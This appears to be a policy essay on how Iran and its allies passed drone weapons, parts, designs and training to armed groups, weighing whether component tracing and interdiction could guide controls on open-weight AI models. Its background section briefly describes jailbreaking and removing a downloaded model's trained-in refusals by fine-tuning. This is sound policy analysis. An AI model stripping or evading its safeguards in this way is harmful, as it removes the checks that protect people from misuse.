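# Drone Technology Passed to Armed Groups and What Tracing and Interdiction Can Teach About Open-Weight AI Models

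## Background: proxies, state patrons and open-weight models

On 7 November 2004 Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports, flew a small drone it called the Mirsad-1 over northern Israel as far as the coastal town of Nahariya. The Israeli army confirmed the flight the same day and described the drone as Iranian, the news agency AFP reported in *Hezbollah flies drone over Israel* (2004). The flight made Hezbollah the first non-state group known to have used a drone for military purposes, according to The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis*, a study of how Iran and its allies build up armed groups.

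Hezbollah could not keep the aircraft flying on its own. In April 2005 a Lebanese businessman, Qassim Daoud, told American diplomats that Iran had delivered three Mirsad-1s and that only one still worked. One had crash-landed at the end of the November flight. Another had arrived with a mechanical defect, and the repair was "beyond Hizballah's technical capability", according to the diplomats' cable to Washington, U.S. Embassy Beirut's *Syrian Intelligence May Have Worked with Hizballah on UAV Launchings* (2005). Daoud was passing on what officers of the Lebanese Army and of Amal, another Shia movement, had said. The Century Foundation's retelling has an Iranian technician doing the repair, but the cable mentions no technician. Flight International gave the number of aircraft as eight. The accounts from the time do agree that Hezbollah depended on Iranian help. *Iranians Had Key Role in Hizballah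 Drone Launch* (Schiff, 2004) reports that drone experts from Iran's Revolutionary Guards took part in the launch, and Flight International also reported that the Guards were thought to have helped.

When a company publishes an artificial intelligence model for download, users can copy the file, run it without the company's help, and fetch another copy if the first one breaks. They do need a powerful enough computer and some skill, but anyone can supply those. With the Mirsad-1, Iran could also provide or withhold the people who could launch and repair the drone. A company that has published a model has given up most of that control over its users.

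### Patrons, proxies and drones

A *state patron* is a government that gives an armed group weapons, money, training or designs. A *proxy* is an armed group outside a state's own forces that a patron supports, whether or not the patron commands it. Some specialists dislike the word "proxy" because it usually suggests obedience. Ali Ahmadi, a fellow at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, objected to it in an interview with Ebrahim, in *Iran’s allied militias prove their value in Tehran’s widening war*, saying that each of Iran's allies has its own identity and interests.

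Patrons control some groups much more than others. The Middle East Institute's *Axis of Resistance Backgrounder 2025* (2026) gives two examples. After a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, Iran told its Iraqi allies to hold back, and they did. Yet many scholars think Iran has little control over the decisions of Yemen's Houthis. Both the Iraqi groups and the Houthis are proxies in the broad sense, which is more useful for studying transfers because a drone changes hands in much the same way whether or not the recipient takes orders afterwards.

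A *one-way attack drone* is an unmanned aircraft that flies to its target and explodes there. It can do some of the work of a precision missile and costs tens of thousands of dollars, while the missile may cost hundreds of thousands or millions. Defenders often shoot these drones down with interceptors worth millions. The Century Foundation, using data from the conflict-monitoring project ACLED, counts 140 conflict incidents involving drones of all kinds in 2016 and more than 58,000 in 2025.

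*Guidance parts* are the sensors, receivers and electronics that keep a drone or missile on course. Many parts of a cheap drone, including its engine, are *dual-use goods*, which have both civilian and military uses. These goods travel in the same containers as other cargo, so The Century Foundation thinks "smuggling" no longer describes the trade very well.

### Iran and the groups it supports

Iran has been the most prominent patron in the spread of drones to armed groups. It works mainly through the Quds Force, the foreign-operations branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military organisation with great political influence. The 1980–88 war with Iraq ruined much of Iran's air force and navy, and the government then concentrated on missiles and drones, which were cheaper. It also came to see allied armed groups abroad as a way of keeping war off Iranian soil, a strategy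 known as forward defence. According to the Middle East Institute, this approach also appealed to Iran because a heavily sanctioned country could afford it and could deny responsibility for what its allies did. Iran and these allies call themselves the Axis of Resistance.

Hezbollah is the oldest and closest of the allies. The IRGC formed it from smaller Lebanese Shia factions after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, and it pledges allegiance to Iran's supreme leader. It fought Israel to a standstill in 2006 and carried out about 1,500 drone attacks in the regional war of 2023–25.

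Hamas, the Sunni Palestinian movement that has ruled in Gaza since 2007, does not share Iran's branch of Islam. It sought a patron in the early 1990s, when Iran was looking for Palestinians who rejected the Oslo peace accords with Israel. The two fell out for several years in the early 2010s, and the blockade of Gaza has always limited what Iran could send.

The Houthis, or Ansar Allah, come from Yemen's Zaydi Shia minority. When the Mirsad-1 first flew, they were a small insurgency armed with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. They seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014. By 2024 they had launched more than a thousand drones and missiles at Red Sea shipping and Israel, some at targets 2,600 kilometres away. They could also repair their own drones.

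Most of the Iraqi groups belong to the Popular Mobilization Forces, an umbrella of mainly Shia militias that formed in 2014 to fight the Islamic State and nominally answers to Iraq's prime minister. A smaller circle closest to Tehran fights as the Islamic Resistance in Iraq. Its leading member is Kata'ib Hezbollah, which is separate from the Lebanese Hezbollah. Iran can send these groups arms straight across the border, so they have had less reason to learn to make their own. They don't always fight when Iran does. The militias sat out the June 2025 war, partly because of an election, though Kata'ib Hezbollah has since refused to disarm, according to The Cipher Brief.

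All of them have been at war for much of the past three years. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Hezbollah opened fire the next day. Israel devastated Gaza and killed much of Hezbollah's senior leadership. In December 2024 Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, whose territory had linked Iran to Lebanon by land. The United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began Operation Epic Fury, a war on Iran in which they killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hezbollah and Iraqi militias joined on Iran's side (The Soufan Center, *Iran Taps Its Axis of Resistance for Reinforcement*, 2026). A memorandum between Washington and Tehran in June provided for a ceasefire in Lebanon, but Israel and Hezbollah kept fighting (Ebrahim and Lister, *Why is there fighting in Lebanon?*, 2026). Further talks ended without a breakthrough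 at the start of November (Reuters, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish with no breakthrough*, 2026). In December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and the Houthis were in open conflict with Saudi Arabia (Critical Threats, *Iran Update, December 1, 2026*, 2026).

Analysts disagree about how much these wars have weakened Iran's network, which bears on whether cutting supply lines works. *The Degradation of Iran's Proxy Model*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that the network has eroded. Hezbollah had lost 176 commanders by the ceasefire of November 2024 and, on Israeli estimates, about four-fifths of its medium-range missiles, and Iran's allies did little to help Iran during Epic Fury. The Century Foundation thinks the network can be damaged but not eliminated, because several groups now know how to build weapons and where to buy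 the parts, and because their supply routes shifted when Assad fell.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. The Belfer Center mostly counts what the groups have lost and asks whether they still serve Tehran, while The Century Foundation asks whether they can replace their losses. A group can lose most of its stockpile but keep its engineers and suppliers. Events in the summer of 2026 fit the second account somewhat better. Ebrahim reported Houthi missile strikes on two Saudi oil complexes, with extensive damage to one. Those strikes prove that the Houthis still had missiles, but not that they could make new ones.

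### Models that anyone can download

An AI model that writes text or computer code is a large collection of numbers, called *weights*, which are learned in training and determine what the model does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training a model takes enormous computing power, but running it takes far less. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published for download.

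Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. Many developers publish a model's weights but keep the training data and much of the code private, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations. People who download such a model can run and alter it, but could not recreate it from scratch. Hezbollah was in a similar position in 2005 with its one working drone, which it could not have built. Unlike someone with a model file, however, Hezbollah could not copy what it had.

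The usual way to alter a model is *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, for example. The result is a *derivative model*, a term that also covers models made by merging (combining the weights of several models) or compression (shrinking a model so that it runs on a smaller computer). Derivatives can themselves be modified to make new ones, and the original developer may not know about any of them.

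A *safeguard* is training or software meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the effect of that training is stored in the weights and copied with them. A developer can also run a separate program that checks the questions and answers, but that program works only where somebody chooses to run it.

When people use a model through the developer's own service, the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can monitor and filter requests and answers, close accounts, fix a weak safeguard for all users at once, or withdraw the model. This control is imperfect because users find wordings that get past the safeguards, which is called jailbreaking, and someone who loses an account may open another. Still, each request gives the developer another chance to notice misuse.

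Those chances are gone once a model is downloaded. The user decides whether to run any filter, and can cheaply remove the model's trained-in refusals by fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened these refusals by accident. The developer cannot recall the copies. A licence can forbid some uses but is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited. In mid-2025 they acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argued that waiting for it would be a serious mistake.

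### The question and four conditions

Governments and investigators have had two decades to learn how to deal with proxies' drones. In *component tracing*, investigators identify a recovered part and follow its sales from the maker to the last known holder. In *interdiction*, navies and customs services seize goods on their way to a recipient. Sanctions authorities look for a *choke point*, a supplier, place or service that most of a flow must pass through. Which of these methods, if any, could limit the misuse of open-weight models?

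A method is a usable precedent if it would work on models for the same reason that it works on drones. That is more likely the more fully four conditions hold:

1. The thing can be recognised after someone has altered it.
2. It passes through places where someone can stop it.
3. The recipient cannot easily make or replace it.
4. Stopping it costs legitimate users little.

The Century Foundation's advice on drones aims only to slow their spread, constrain the armed groups and allow more time for politics. A method that did as much for AI models would be worth having, and it would be unfair to expect more of the drone precedent than it achieved with drones.

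In 2004, the Israeli army identified a Hezbollah drone as Iranian within hours, even though Hezbollah had renamed it. Sources disagree about the design. The Century Foundation says it was an Ababil-T, while Flight International and the Federation of American Scientists' *Hezbollah and the Use of Drones as a Weapon of Terrorism* trace it to the Mohajer. Its Iranian origin was clear without settling that question. A drone can be recognised by its shape and by parts that somebody manufactured and sold. Fine-tuning changes an AI model's weights and perhaps much of its behaviour, and only experiments can show how much of its origin a test can still detect.

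Interdiction depends on places where someone can stop the goods, and that condition has become harder to meet for drones as well. The Century Foundation argues that trade in drone parts once ran through a few hubs but now runs through a web of commercial suppliers, many of them in Asia, and that losing any one of them would not halt it. If this is right, a comparison with the drone trade of 2004 would make interdiction look like a better model for AI policy than it is. An open-weight model starts with its developer, but after publication anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

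Replacement is where drones and models differ most, I would argue, if the comparison is between single items.

A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it is used, so a group that fires them needs a constant supply, and every delivery gives a navy or customs service another chance to intercept them. An open-weight model does not wear out, so one download is enough until the user wants a newer model, and only then is there another chance to intervene. Armed groups can also come to depend less on drone deliveries over time, since those that reach the upper stages of what The Century Foundation calls the capability ladder build their own drones from commercial parts.

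How much a government's action harms legitimate users depends on what it stops. Seizing a finished attack drone deprives no civilian of anything, but restricting an ordinary engine or receiver affects everyone else who buys it. Open-weight models are more like the engine, because researchers and companies use them for the same features that make them hard to control, chiefly the ability to modify the models and run them on their own machines. The loss from restricting them is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic benefits and relied on related work, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That figure is for open-source software in general, and the share that open-weight models might account for is unknown.

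## What a state patron passes on: weapons, parts, designs and know-how

A state patron can help an armed group get drones by giving it finished weapons, parts, designs or skills. News reports tend to call all of these arms transfers. The difference matters for prevention because a navy can intercept a boat carrying drones but has no obvious way to stop the patron from teaching the group to make them.

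### Four things a patron can give

Finished weapons are the easiest to stop because they are bulky and have no civilian use, and an air force can destroy them in a warehouse if the navy misses them at sea. A patron that supplies only finished weapons also keeps a good deal of influence, because a group that launches its drones or gives them to an ally has to ask for more.

Parts are harder to stop because most of them are dual-use goods. The Century Foundation notes that many become illicit only on the last leg of their journey, when they reach someone under sanctions. A group that builds drones needs a steady supply of parts, but not necessarily from its patron. About 60% of the parts and materials in the Houthis' Qasef-2K, a Yemeni version of an Iranian one-way attack drone, come from China, and only around 15% from Iran.

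A design is information, so a patron can share it without losing it. An engineer can carry one across a border on a memory stick, and seizing that copy achieves little if another exists. Good enough engineers can also work out a design from a finished weapon. The United States modelled its cheap attack drone, LUCAS, on captured Iranian Shahed-136s. A group that has a design still has to find the parts and the people who can work from the drawings.

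Teachers keep the skills they pass on, and their pupils can teach others. An enemy can kill the engineers, but stopping them from travelling has proved very hard. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* (2026), an earlier study from the same project, reports that nobody has captured a senior Houthi, Iranian or Lebanese operative entering or leaving Yemen since the civil war there began. Skilled people scatter when a patron's bases close. After Assad fell, Syrian drone and arms specialists reportedly left for Iraq, Iran and Yemen, so one part of Iran's network lost their skills and another may have gained them.

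A published AI model doesn't fit neatly into the categories of weapons, parts, designs or know-how. It can be copied as easily as a design but needs no workshop or parts, and it can do a little of the teaching by answering questions a trainee would once have asked an instructor. Methods that work on drones because weapons and parts are scarce will therefore probably work badly on models. Methods that exploit a shortage of skilled people might work somewhat better, as long as running and adapting a large model takes expertise.

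### The capability ladder

Century International, The Century Foundation's foreign affairs arm, describes a five-stage capability ladder by which Iran builds up its allies: cultivate, fight, strike, build and expand. Its researchers drew on more than 250 interviews and databases of seizures, sanctions and training. They tracked long-range drones in particular because a group's drones are good evidence of who has helped it.

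At the *cultivate* stage the IRGC makes small investments in many possible partners, much as a venture capital fund does. In Yemen it courted politicians, businessmen and southern separatists as well as the Houthis. The separatists say Iran gave them little military help once it saw that they did not share its outlook, and in 2015 they fought the Houthis. Iran invested heavily in the Houthis only after they had proved themselves by taking their home province in 2011 and the capital in 2014.

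At the *fight* stage, instructors from the IRGC or Hezbollah teach basic tactics and look for people worth training further. Promising recruits go to Lebanon or Iran for longer courses, which include lectures on Iranian ideology. The lectures convert few people, but Century International thinks they are really used to pick out commanders who will work closely with the IRGC.

Some groups never get beyond this stage. The IRGC recruited the Fatemiyoun Division from Afghan Shia and sent it to fight in Syria, where its men trained at the same sites as fighters from Hezbollah, Yemen and Iraq. But the IRGC gave them only basic combat training and used them on dangerous fronts where it was short of men. It did not teach them to use advanced weapons or help them build their own command structure. They had no power base at home and no other patron, so they were in a poor position to ask for more.

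Groups at the *strike* stage receive weapons that can hit distant targets. In Iraq, Iran gave these only to the militias closest to it. Since February 2026, those militias have launched hundreds of drones at Israel and Gulf infrastructure. They seem to have stayed at this stage mostly because the land border with Iran keeps them supplied. The IRGC also supervises Kata'ib Hezbollah so closely that the group works almost as an IRGC unit.

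Iran moved other allies to the *build* stage when it could no longer get enough weapons to them. Around 2007, Hezbollah and Hamas both needed to rearm, but Israel was blockading Gaza and Western navies were looking for Iranian arms at sea. Once Iran saw that Israel and its partners were regularly intercepting finished weapons bound for Gaza, it set up months-long courses for Hamas engineers with a background in physics or chemistry. The graduates went home with blueprints and knew how to buy what they needed through ordinary commerce. The interceptions stopped a lot of weapons, but they also pushed Iran towards a kind of transfer that was much harder to intercept.

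The Houthis moved on to building weapons themselves faster than any other group. In 2018 Houthi-affiliated media broadcast film of the movement's de facto president touring workshops where Yemenis were making drone bodies and assembling mines. The Houthis now have at least four production or assembly lines, covering mines and improvised bombs, missiles, air and sea drones, and some small arms.

A group at the *expand* stage builds up allies of its own, and Hezbollah was the first to reach that stage. In December 1992 Israel deported 415 Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad activists to southern Lebanon, where they spent more than a year close to Hezbollah. The friendships they formed later grew into a Hezbollah unit for Palestinian operations. Hezbollah went on to train Iraqi militias and then the Houthis. Yemeni sources told Century International that Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah,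 decided to invest in the Houthis before Iran had committed to them. Hezbollah's instructors also got on better with Yemenis than the Iranians did, and a Yemeni tribal figure called them "flexible enough for the Houthis and rigid enough for the Iranians".

Century International accepts that the stages do not always come in this order. Hamas was making crude rockets by about 2001, some years before the engineers' courses. The Houthis made their own mines and bombs before Iran sent them any drones. Hezbollah was already teaching others in 2006, though not long before it had been unable to repair a drone. It makes more sense to assign a stage to each of a group's weapons than to the group as a whole, and the stages describe long-range drones best.

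### The tipping point

According to Century International, a group can pass a *capability tipping point* during the build stage. By then it can make and use advanced weapons from parts it buys through its own suppliers, and enough people share the knowledge that losing an engineer or a buyer hurts the group but does not cripple it.

Hezbollah began recruiting from the Amhaz, a Lebanese clan, in the 1980s, when the clan was relatively unimportant. In 1998 a member was caught running a cell in Canada that bought electronics for Hezbollah's early drone programme. In 2014 the United States sanctioned another member's mobile-phone business for supplying drone engines and navigation equipment. In 2024 Israel killed a third member, a specialist in satellite-guided drones. Hezbollah's drone programme continued after each of these setbacks. Most of the clan's members were never involved in the programme,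 and some serve in the Lebanese army.

Century International names five factors that decide whether a group advances:

1. *Organisational capacity*: discipline, good leaders and the ability to govern as well as fight.
2. *Network reach*: how well the group can bring in engineers, traders and smugglers from outside its original circle. It rarely has enough of them among its founders.
3. *Material constraints*: the territory, ports and workshops it controls. The Houthis hold major cargo ports and Hamas has never had anything comparable.
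4. *Ideological and relational fit*: how far the patron trusts the group, which does not require them to share a religion.
5. *Context*: wars and other crises that give the patron a reason to invest. Saudi Arabia's intervention in Yemen in 2015 gave Iran one.

The researchers do not weigh these factors against each other or score groups on them, so the list explains past cases better than it would predict new ones. The Iraqi militias, for example, seem to have stopped advancing because they have plenty of ideological fit and easy supply, two factors that ought to help a group advance.

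The tipping point has a similar weakness. The best evidence for it is that Hezbollah rearmed sooner than expected after Israel claimed to have destroyed more than two-thirds of its rockets and drones. But if analysts recognise the tipping point mainly by a group's recovery, they cannot also use it to explain the recovery. Century International also uses the term somewhat inconsistently. *Beyond the Axis* applies it to a whole group, while in the earlier study the Houthis have passed it for some weapons and not for others. The narrower usage fits the evidence from Yemen better.

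### From weapons to materials

That evidence comes largely from seized cargo. For the Century Foundation's earlier study, researchers compiled a database of almost 140 land and sea seizures of goods bound for the Houthis, listing more than 370 items. They used American military statements, reports by United Nations investigators, local news and documents that officials shared with them privately.

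Over ten years, the seizures shifted toward parts and materials. By 2020, about 35% of them involved parts and raw materials, mainly for landmines. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80% of the items seized were materials for making weapons. China also overtook Iran as the main source. From 2021 to 2025, 35% of the items came from China and 21% from Iran.

The project's two reports describe the same figure, 37.5%, differently. *Beyond the Axis*, from The Century Foundation, gives it as the share of complete Iranian weapons among items intercepted in the first year of the Yemen war, and contrasts it with less than 14% in 2024. The earlier study, which it cites, gives 37.5% as the share of Iranian goods of any kind among forty items from 2015 to 2018. Fifteen items out of forty is exactly 37.5%, so the earlier description is probably right. If so, the fall from 37.5% to less than 14% compares different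 things over different periods and is not evidence of a trend. The figure of more than 80% does not depend on the 37.5% figure.

Even that figure covers only what the authorities caught. The researchers consider 10% to 20% a reasonable estimate of the share of arms intercepted, judging partly by the numbers of drone engines seized and drones launched. Some goods are rarely seized. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, yet only one seized shipment has contained motors for them. The count also depends on where the authorities search. In 2025 American sanctions and Israeli strikes pushed container traffic away from Houthi ports to Aden, where government forces could open the boxes, and this alone would have raised the count of machinery and parts. Finally, the database counts kinds of goods, so a consignment of fertiliser and a crate of rifles may each be one item.

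Other evidence points the same way. Around 2020, UN investigators and arms experts noticed that some Houthi missiles, drones and mines were more crudely made than earlier Iranian ones, and concluded that they were being assembled in Yemen. The researchers also used satellite images to measure night-time light at six places in northern Yemen where the Houthis probably make or store weapons. The light began to increase in 2020 and rose fastest between 2023 and 2025. Light proves only that people were active there, but the timing fits. It seems safe to conclude that the Houthis have shifted towards making weapons. The data cannot establish what share of their arsenal they make, and a group can import many more parts while still importing as many finished missiles as before.

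### Training outside Iran

Training leaves fewer traces than cargo, so there is less data on it. The Century Foundation compiled a list of about forty reported drone training events between 2010 and 2024, using public reports, military intelligence assessments and interviews. In 2010 every known event took place in Iran, with Iranian instructors. Training in Lebanon and Syria is recorded from 2011. From 2015 half of the events took place outside Iran, and Hezbollah ran some courses jointly with the Iranians and others alone. By the early 2020s Iran's allies were leading more and more of the training, though usually under IRGC supervision. In 2024 Hezbollah taught Russian soldiers in Syria to use Iranian attack drones.

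Forty events in fifteen years is fewer than three a year, so the statement that all training took place in Iran in 2010 may rest on one or two reports. A single new report would change the yearly percentages. Journalists and intelligence services were also watching Syria far more closely after its civil war began. Still, even a few recorded courses prove that people other than Iranians can now do the teaching.

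Training courses can be large. In 2023, thirty to forty Houthis took specialised drone and missile training in Syria, and a year later more than seventy Houthi technicians attended a single session in Iraq. Yemeni politicians claim that more than 1,500 foreign instructors work in Yemen, while a former senior American military leader put the number at "dozens".

If several countries and teachers can provide training, bombing the original school achieves much less than it would have in 2010. Skills have become a little like an open-weight model, since Iran could close its own courses without closing Hezbollah's. The comparison has limits, because a course takes months, students have to travel, and the quality of the engineers depends on the teacher.

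### What the Houthis still cannot make

The Houthis make missile bodies, fuel and explosives themselves but still rely on Iran for designs, guidance systems and motors. They are much closer to self-sufficiency in simple drones and mines. For the Century Foundation's earlier study, an arms expert compared the main Houthi missiles and drones with Iran's and found an Iranian counterpart for each one. The Houthis' leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, was exaggerating when he boasted in October 2025 that Yemen led the Arab states in military production, from pistols to missiles.

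The largest recorded Iranian shipment, which government-aligned Yemeni forces seized from a dhow in June 2025, included missiles, seeker heads and more than a hundred drone engines. The National (2026) reported that investigators found labels on some of the missile parts with the missiles' Iranian names instead of the names the Houthis use. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on the same investigation, reported that the missiles needed assembling, so whoever received them must have had some technical skill. The electronics in them were less than two years old, which suggests that Iran was still sending new models rather than clearing out old stock.

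The war of 2026 has strained this dependence. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, described heavy bombing of Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port where the smuggling route to the Houthis begins. Given what the Houthis can make themselves, they should run short of guided missiles well before drones. If they kept firing new types of missile for a year or two without Iranian deliveries, the experts would have underestimated what they can make.

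Like the Houthis, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model relies on others for the next generation of models, but the Houthis need a new motor for every missile, not just for each new type.

### Are the Houthis a proxy?

This dependence is one reason many Western officials call the Houthis an Iranian proxy. The Century Foundation's earlier study describes a small group of Quds Force and Hezbollah operatives who work with senior Houthis on a multi-year strategy for manufacturing, procurement and training. It also found that Houthi leaders run their own buying and smuggling networks.

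The Houthis present themselves as a government. Since November 2023 they have claimed their Red Sea attacks in the name of the armed forces of the Republic of Yemen, according to an analysis from Marine Corps University. They waited a month before joining the war that began in February 2026, and then fired at Israel. They may have chosen the timing themselves, since an obedient proxy would probably have moved sooner, when Iran was under the heaviest attack. Iran may also have asked them to wait, and outsiders have no good way of telling which.

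Iranian officials have regularly denied arming the Houthis and say that the group makes its own decisions. The seized missiles make the denial very hard to believe. Iran previously denied any knowledge of the Shahed-136, and that denial more or less held until Russia began buying the drones in 2022. The claim that the Houthis decide for themselves is much more plausible, because they had their own war and their own enemies before Iran took much interest in them.

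The Houthis are still an Iranian proxy in the broad sense, but a policymaker can't tell from that label whether pressure on Tehran will change what they do. That depends on how much they still need from Iran, which is a great deal for missiles and much less for drones. Century International prefers to call the relationship interdependence, and Iran does get something in return. The Houthis flew the long-range Sammad drones before anyone had seen them in Iran's arsenal, and Iraqi militias later paraded the same type. In effect, Iran tested a design in Yemen and then passed it on.

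### The Houthis as teachers

The Houthis now seem to be doing for others what Hezbollah did for them. A regional security source told The National (2026) that Hezbollah had taught them how to build a network of spies and smugglers, mainly by offering money, weapons and training. The best-known group they have helped is al-Shabaab, an armed movement in Somalia with links to al-Qaeda. Unlike the Houthis, al-Shabaab is Sunni, so religion does not explain the partnership.

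In September 2024 security forces in the Yemeni port of Mukalla detained a Somali, Ahmed Elmi Samatar, who confessed to belonging to al-Shabaab. He had helped its fighters reach Yemen, where they learned basic tactics, bomb-making and the use of drones, and had arranged for Houthis to visit Somalia. RANE (2025), a risk-intelligence company, reports that a Somali go-between admitted organising travel for about 400 al-Shabaab fighters and hosting two Houthi engineers, who taught al-Shabaab cells to adapt drones and maintain weapons. The go-between is very likely Samatar, in which case much of the detail comes from one prisoner's confession, though Century International also interviewed Somali, Yemeni and Western officials.

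In February 2025, United Nations investigators described the relationship between the Houthis and al-Shabaab as "transactional or opportunistic", according to ADF (2025), an American military magazine about Africa. Al-Shabaab had asked for advanced weapons and training, and the Houthis wanted more piracy against cargo ships. By then al-Shabaab had received some small arms and technical expertise. The Africa Center (2025), a research institute of the US Defense Department, made a much stronger claim, listing armed drones and ballistic missiles among al-Shabaab's gains. The claim about missiles is doubtful. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the Houthis could easily pass on Qasef drones, which are cheap and need little support, but are unlikely to send advanced missiles, because al-Shabaab would need a lot of training and logistical help to use them. The Houthis also have few missiles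 to spare, since they cannot make the motors.

Al-Shabaab is so far somewhere between the cultivate and fight stages. The Century Foundation's *From Spoke to Hub* (2026), a study of the Houthis in Africa, describes their expansion as early and by no means certain to succeed. One attempt has already failed. Between 2016 and 2024 the Houthis trained about 150 men from the Afar, a people who live on both sides of the borders between Eritrea, Ethiopia and Djibouti, and sent some of them to fight in Yemen. When the Afar leader organised a strike over the number of his men at the front, the Houthis killed him and the relationship collapsed.

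The Houthis now have more opportunities. *How Houthi Military Aggression in the Red Sea Threatens Africa* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that they captured territory at the mouth of the Red Sea in September 2026, which brings them closer to the African coast. Al-Shabaab also helps them in return. RANE describes Somalia as both a transit point for weapons going to Yemen and a destination for weapons coming from it. This exchange of goods and favours gives the Houthis a reason to keep teaching Al-Shabaab regardless of what Iran wants.

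### Sudan, and a patron outside Iran's network

Sudan has been in a civil war since 2023 between the regular army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force. Iran supplies the army, and flew in large, reusable Mohajer-6 drones after the two countries renewed their ties around 2024. In July 2025 Sudan's state arms maker exhibited a smaller one-way attack drone, the Safaroog, at a defence fair in Istanbul. It looks almost identical to Iran's Ababil-T, which the Houthis build as the Qasef-2K.

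The Century Foundation takes the likeness as a sign that the Houthis helped, and officials in the region have reported Houthi instructors working alongside the IRGC in Sudan. The inference is reasonable but not strong. A matching shape shows where the design came from, but Iran could have sent it directly. Sudan had an agreement with Iran until the mid-2010s to build a different drone, so its engineers did not need the Houthis to introduce them to Iran. The army also had not been seen using the Safaroog in battle when The Century Foundation published its findings.

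The ladder is based on Iran's allies, so it needs testing on a group with a different alleged patron, such as the RSF. Some regional officials and observers told Century International that the United Arab Emirates has made support for armed groups a pillar of its policy in Sudan, Libya, Somalia and Yemen. Emirati officials deny some of these relationships, including any supply of arms to the RSF, and say that where they do work with such groups, they are protecting their country's security. Ethiopia, an Emirati ally, reportedly hosts RSF fighters and lets them launch drones from its territory. If so, it provides a form of support that the ladder leaves out, a safe place to launch from.

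If the allegations about the Emirates are true, the lower stages of the ladder fit quite well, because almost any patron has to choose a partner, train it and arm it. The build stage fits less well. Iran began teaching its allies to make weapons because Israel and Western navies were intercepting the finished ones, and because it was under heavy sanctions. The Emirates is a rich trading hub and faces nothing comparable. It could supply an ally with finished drones for years without teaching it to build them, much as Iran has done in Iraq. The RSF would then be well armed but dependent, and would suffer badly if its supplier withdrew.

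This would mean the ladder describes what a patron does under pressure rather than what patrons do in general. It also suggests that stopping finished weapons has an easily overlooked drawback, since the patron may respond by teaching the group to make its own, as happened in Gaza within a few years.

A group may also be able to do without the patron. Century International concedes that anyone with an internet connection and a credit card can now buy most of the parts for an armed drone and learn to assemble it from online tutorials. But it thinks Iranian training still gives a group something tutorials cannot, an organisation of engineers, buyers and smugglers who trust each other. That is probably true for drones that fly a thousand kilometres. It is already much less true for small drones with a range of a few kilometres, so the ladder is of little use for understanding how groups get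 those.

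## How investigators trace a drone part and what the trace proves

Outside investigators have tested Iran's denials, and the Houthis' claim to design and build their own drones, mainly by taking captured weapons apart. Much of the work is reading numbers off small components and writing to their manufacturers. This method is quite good at showing where a drone's parts came from, but much worse at showing who sent the drone or ordered its launch.

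### Who does the tracing

Much of the published evidence on Houthi drones comes from Conflict Armament Research (CAR). CAR's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* describes it as an independent organisation that has existed since 2011. Its field teams work alongside governments and local security forces, and document weapons that armed groups have lost, surrendered or left behind. The European Union pays for CAR's public database, iTrace.

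Investigators can seldom learn much from a part unless someone has already recorded the same part elsewhere, which is why a database matters. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* (2020) matches components from Houthi drones with components found in Iranian-made drones, in home-made bombs in Yemen and Bahrain, and on the Jihan 1, a ship carrying weapons from Iran that Yemeni forces stopped in January 2013.

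The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen does similar work with an official mandate. Its five members, appointed by the Secretary-General, report to the Security Council on the sanctions the Council imposed in 2014 and the arms embargo it added in 2015. The Panel's rules, set out in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025), call for documentary evidence, corroboration from independent sources and a chance for those concerned to reply.

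The Panel depends on replies to its letters. It sent 87 for the 2025 report, nearly all to governments, and 55 were still unanswered in mid-August. Not all of those were about weapons, because the Panel also covers finance and human rights. But if a trace leads to a country whose government ignores the letter, the Panel may have no way to continue. It was also short of people. Four members started work in April 2025, after a gap of three and a half months, and the arms expert did not start until October, after the report was finished. So the report has no detailed analysis of weapons, although government-aligned forces had seized 750 tonnes of weapons and related goods that June.

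### From a wreck to a maker's reply

In February 2017 the Houthis displayed a one-way attack drone called the Qasef-1 and said it was their own work. Conflict Armament Research had already begun examining captured examples, and its *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow from the start.

Investigators first need someone to show them the weapon. In this case, the Presidential Guard of the United Arab Emirates, which was fighting the Houthis as part of the Saudi-led coalition, let CAR examine seven Qasef-1s and a damaged engine. The Guard said it had taken six of the drones from a truck in Marib, in central Yemen, and the seventh from a crash site near Aden airport. The engine came from the scene of an attack.

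The team photographs each item and records who recovered it, where and when. This custody record has to cover the time before the team arrived. The Guard had held the Aden drone for about three months before CAR documented it, so CAR had to rely on interviews and documents from unnamed officials for its earlier history.

Next the team takes the weapon apart and looks for serial numbers, date codes and labels. The numbers on the Qasef-1s' bodies and wings matched numbers handwritten on parts inside. Four of the seven drones had numbers ending in 33, 34, 38 and 39, and CAR concluded that they came from the same production line. Batch codes also suggested that the drones had arrived in two shipments. The markings are good evidence of a common assembler, but a workshop in Yemen could number its drones the same way as one in Iran.

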